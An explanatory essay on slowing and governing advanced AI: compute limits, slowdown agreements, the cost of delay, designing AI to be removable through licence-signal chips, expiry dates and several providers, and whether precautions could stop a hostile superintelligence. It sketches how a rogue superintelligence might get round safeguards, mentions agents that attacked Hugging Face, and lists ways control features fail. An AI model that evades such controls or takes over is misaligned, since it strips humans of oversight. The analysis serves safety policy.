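In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building superintelligence. He thinks the worst risks come from systems that combine great autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments can't easily measure these qualities, but they can measure computing power, and only a handful of companies make the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. He therefore proposes hard international limits on how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system and how fast they may run it. Developers of systems that combined all three qualities would be strictly liable for any harm, while developers of more limited systems would face ordinary liability.

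Aguirre wants governments to act before such a system exists, because a company that has spent a fortune building one will be under enormous pressure to use it. He admits that limits on computation would weaken over time. In image recognition, for example, the computation needed for the same performance has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most advanced AI, a limit would have to be about 98 times lower after five years to stop the same system. A limit could therefore work for some years, but governments would need another method by the end of that time.

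In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a much more modest statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI research done by AI systems. They didn't ask for a pause now. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world currently lacks the means to do so. This is an argument from option value, since developing the tools commits nobody to using them. OpenAI responded that the world may need to slow AI progress "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

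Neither the limits nor the brake includes a condition for ending the delay. Tens of thousands of people signed a different statement in late 2025, calling for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. The consensus requirement at least ties the delay to learning something, although opponents of superintelligence could keep the ban in place indefinitely by disputing what counts as a consensus.

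Rivalry is the main obstacle to any slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI developers increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, but that no company can risk slowing down alone. The short pauses of 2026 show that companies can do so for a few weeks. A long slowdown is harder, because cheating brings a larger advantage when AI is advancing quickly. If a country secretly broke an agreement and progressed at ten times the agreed speed, and its rivals took three months to notice, it would gain a lead equal to 27 months of progress at the agreed speed.

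MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, is somewhat more hopeful. He thinks the leaders of both the United States and China would dislike an economy that doubled every six months, because they could lose their own positions. Each side would probably find out if the other sped up, and could then speed up too. Limits on new chips or power stations would be easier to check than limits on software, because other countries can see construction. However, some ways of slowing down would concentrate power. If one country gets far enough ahead, it can go slowly without being overtaken, but it might also be able to dominate everyone else. MacAskill would accept a single leader only if power were divided within it, for example among several companies or several democratic countries.

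### What delay costs

Delay also harms people whom AI could help. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a third of these deaths, a year's delay would mean 20 million more deaths, or about one for every 400 people now alive. The delay would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

On these assumptions, a delay that lowered the chance by one percentage point would be worth it if it lasted less than about four years. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted all the people who could ever live if humanity spread through space, and argued that reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. So two people who agree about the danger of AI can still disagree about delay if one gives much more weight to future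 generations.

Either way, the delay has to reduce the risk. It could increase the risk if careful developers stopped while reckless ones carried on. If everyone stopped but nobody used the time to improve safety, patients would die because of the delay without any gain in safety.

Aguirre answers that people can have most of the benefits without AGI. He wants companies to build "Tool AI", which could be extremely capable but lack at least one of the three dangerous qualities. AlphaFold, for example, is far better than people at its one task but can't run a company. A limit on new systems would also leave doctors and scientists free to use the models they already have. This would considerably reduce the harm from delay, but perhaps not eliminate it. The rapid medical progress that Amodei hopes for comes from systems that can plan and carry out research on their own, which is close to what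 Aguirre wants to ban.

### Securing AI first and leaving lasting decisions for later

Some alignment researchers don't expect a worldwide agreement in time. They think whichever developer first builds a powerful and obedient system may have to use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. That developer should end the immediate danger and leave all lasting decisions to some process that lets humanity learn and change its mind. If the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent, people might still be watching gladiators die, and people today probably have moral blind spots too.

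They give several reasons to trust such a developer. Anyone able to solve alignment would have to be unusually competent and careful. Most people would also do badly by their own standards if they made their present opinions permanent, so a thoughtful developer would have a selfish reason to avoid doing so. Finally, there would be no need to hurry once nobody could destroy the world.

The plan starts with an obedient system, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

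A worse problem, which Hanson raised, is that a group strong enough to stop every other AI project could also keep its power, whatever it had promised. The plan would leave only that group with options, at least for a time, and the group would decide when the emergency was over. Its engineering skill is weak evidence that it would give up power, since many capable rulers have not. The promise would be more credible if outsiders could enforce it, for example if the system stopped working unless several governments regularly renewed their permission.

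### Designing AI so that people can remove it

MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should have to be reauthorised after some period, such as 20 years. Thomas Jefferson made a similar suggestion to James Madison in 1789. Jefferson calculated from tables of life expectancy that most adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years, and argued that every law should expire by then because the dead have no right to govern the living. Madison replied that regular expiry would leave gaps in the law and encourage factions to fight over renewals.

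MacAskill similarly worries that, under his own proposal, groups might spend huge resources on gaining influence at the moment of renewal. He also suggests that a law could expire after a set amount of AI computation instead of a set number of years. If technology advanced ten times as fast as it does now, a 20-year law would span two centuries of change at today's pace.

Temporary terms can also make agreement easier. The countries that founded Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, started with interim agreements. After five years they began to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, other countries were more willing to join the American-led project because the first terms were temporary.

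Expiry dates in law have a mixed record. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Congress gave the government new surveillance powers in the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire a few years later. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. In 2020 it let one of the others lapse, which the government had once used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Expiry can also end useful protections, as happened with New START. An expiry date therefore works best on a permission, such as a licence to use AI in courts, and can be dangerous on a safeguard.

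Aguirre describes a technical version of the same idea. AI chips could be built to do only a limited amount of work before they need a new licence signal. The authorities could then switch a model off by withholding the signal. The model would stop unless people decided to continue, unlike most software, which runs until someone manages to stop it. The chips could also require signatures from, say, any three of five governments, so that no single government could keep the system running.

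Several features could keep AI removable, and each can fail in its own way:

| Feature | What it allows people to do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | End an arrangement without first defeating those who profit from it | Renewal becomes routine |
| Licence signal | Stop a system by doing nothing | Someone breaks the chip's security or controls the signal |
| Outside evaluators | Find faults that the owner would prefer to hide | The owner limits what they can see or publish |
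| Several providers | Drop one system and keep the service | All the systems have the same flaw |
| Practised human skills | Keep working without any AI | Managers cut the practice to save money |

MacAskill wants armies in particular to buy AI from several providers, so that no single company or leader could control all their AI through a hidden loyalty built into one model. He also wants more than one branch of government to oversee that AI. Outside evaluators need freedom to publish as well as access. Anthropic's redactions, for example, limited what METR could show.

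Since January 2025, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks and insurers to plan how they would leave an outside computing supplier that supports a critical function, and to test the plan. This can cover AI services, but a bank could comply by planning to switch from one AI company to another. The rule therefore protects a bank's choice of supplier better than its ability to work without AI.

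That ability requires practice. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite signals. It could get help from the US Merchant Marine Academy, which had kept teaching the skill.

Practicing without AI need not be very expensive. If a hospital's doctors take twice as long to handle a case without AI, and they handle one case in 20 that way, the hospital needs about 5 percent more of their time. But a hospital that competes on price may not want to pay for even this much extra time, so the requirement to practice would have to apply to its competitors too. Regulators could also ask each hospital to switch its AI off for a day every year, which would show whether the staff can manage without it.

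### Preparing for a hostile superintelligence

Any of these features could fail against a superintelligence that wanted to defeat it. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider whether general precautions could protect the world. For example, governments could greatly improve internet security or make laboratories refuse to produce dangerous DNA.

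They think this would almost surely fail. A superintelligence that couldn't order DNA from one lab might find a less careful one abroad, buy robots and build its own laboratory, or do something nobody had thought of. Blocking every route would also block the useful ones, since any system able to do good in the world can also do harm. People could ask AI to repair the internet, but an AI capable of making it safe from a superintelligence would probably be dangerous itself. They conclude that people can realistically stop a rogue superintelligence only before someone creates it, and that extra time helps only if humanity uses it to change course.

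This is a good argument against relying on general preparedness, but it depends on the opponent being vastly more capable than its defenders. Precautions may still work against weaker systems, which will probably come first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 did a lot of damage, yet the company detected the break-in within days. Better security would also help against human criminals who use AI, and surviving an early failure could persuade people to be more careful with stronger systems.

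In the second table above, a hostile superintelligence belongs near the bottom of the right-hand column, where the possible loss is very large and removal is unlikely. In that case waiting is better, provided that people learn something while they wait. For today's office software, designing it to be removable is usually better than waiting. The choice is hard in large part because a company may not know which kind of system it is about to switch on.

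### Solving problems and keeping the ability to solve them

According to the closing window argument, people may lose the ability to make corrections. Protecting that ability therefore matters more than finishing any particular correction, and the argument doesn't imply that humanity has to solve all its large problems before advanced AI arrives.

Suppose there are ten equally serious problems and a 50 percent chance that people will remain able to correct them. If people keep that ability, each problem has a 60 percent chance of eventually being solved. If they lose it, none will be solved. A reformer can either solve one problem now for certain or work on keeping correction possible. Solving one now adds 0.7 to the expected number of solved problems, because that problem already had a 30 percent chance of being solved. Protecting the ability to correct problems does more good if it raises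 the 50 percent chance by at least 12 percentage points.

Few people could achieve such a large increase, but with 100 problems, an increase of 1.2 points would be enough. The list should include problems that nobody has noticed yet, just as few people in ancient Rome saw slavery as something to abolish. Reformers can't solve those problems in advance, so they can only leave later generations free to notice and correct them.

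MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a very good future without having decided what that future should be. Such a society would probably have a very low risk of destroying itself, contain many competing moral views, keep many possible futures open and make major decisions carefully. It could still have serious problems, including some of today's.

Some current problems deserve early attention because they threaten our ability to correct others. A nuclear war could destroy the institutions people need to fix other problems. A government that controls what its citizens read can prevent them from detecting its mistakes. Solving the tax-return problem, by contrast, would save Americans a lot of trouble but do little to keep AI correctable.

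Other problems are urgent in their own right. A child who dies of malaria this year gains nothing from better decisions in 2050, and neither does a hen in a crowded shed. The closing window argument is no reason to abandon either of them, because it is about what future people will be able to change, not how much present suffering matters.

Keeping every option open would also leave torture possible, so someone who mainly wants to prevent extreme suffering may want to rule out torture permanently, as others want to rule out slavery.
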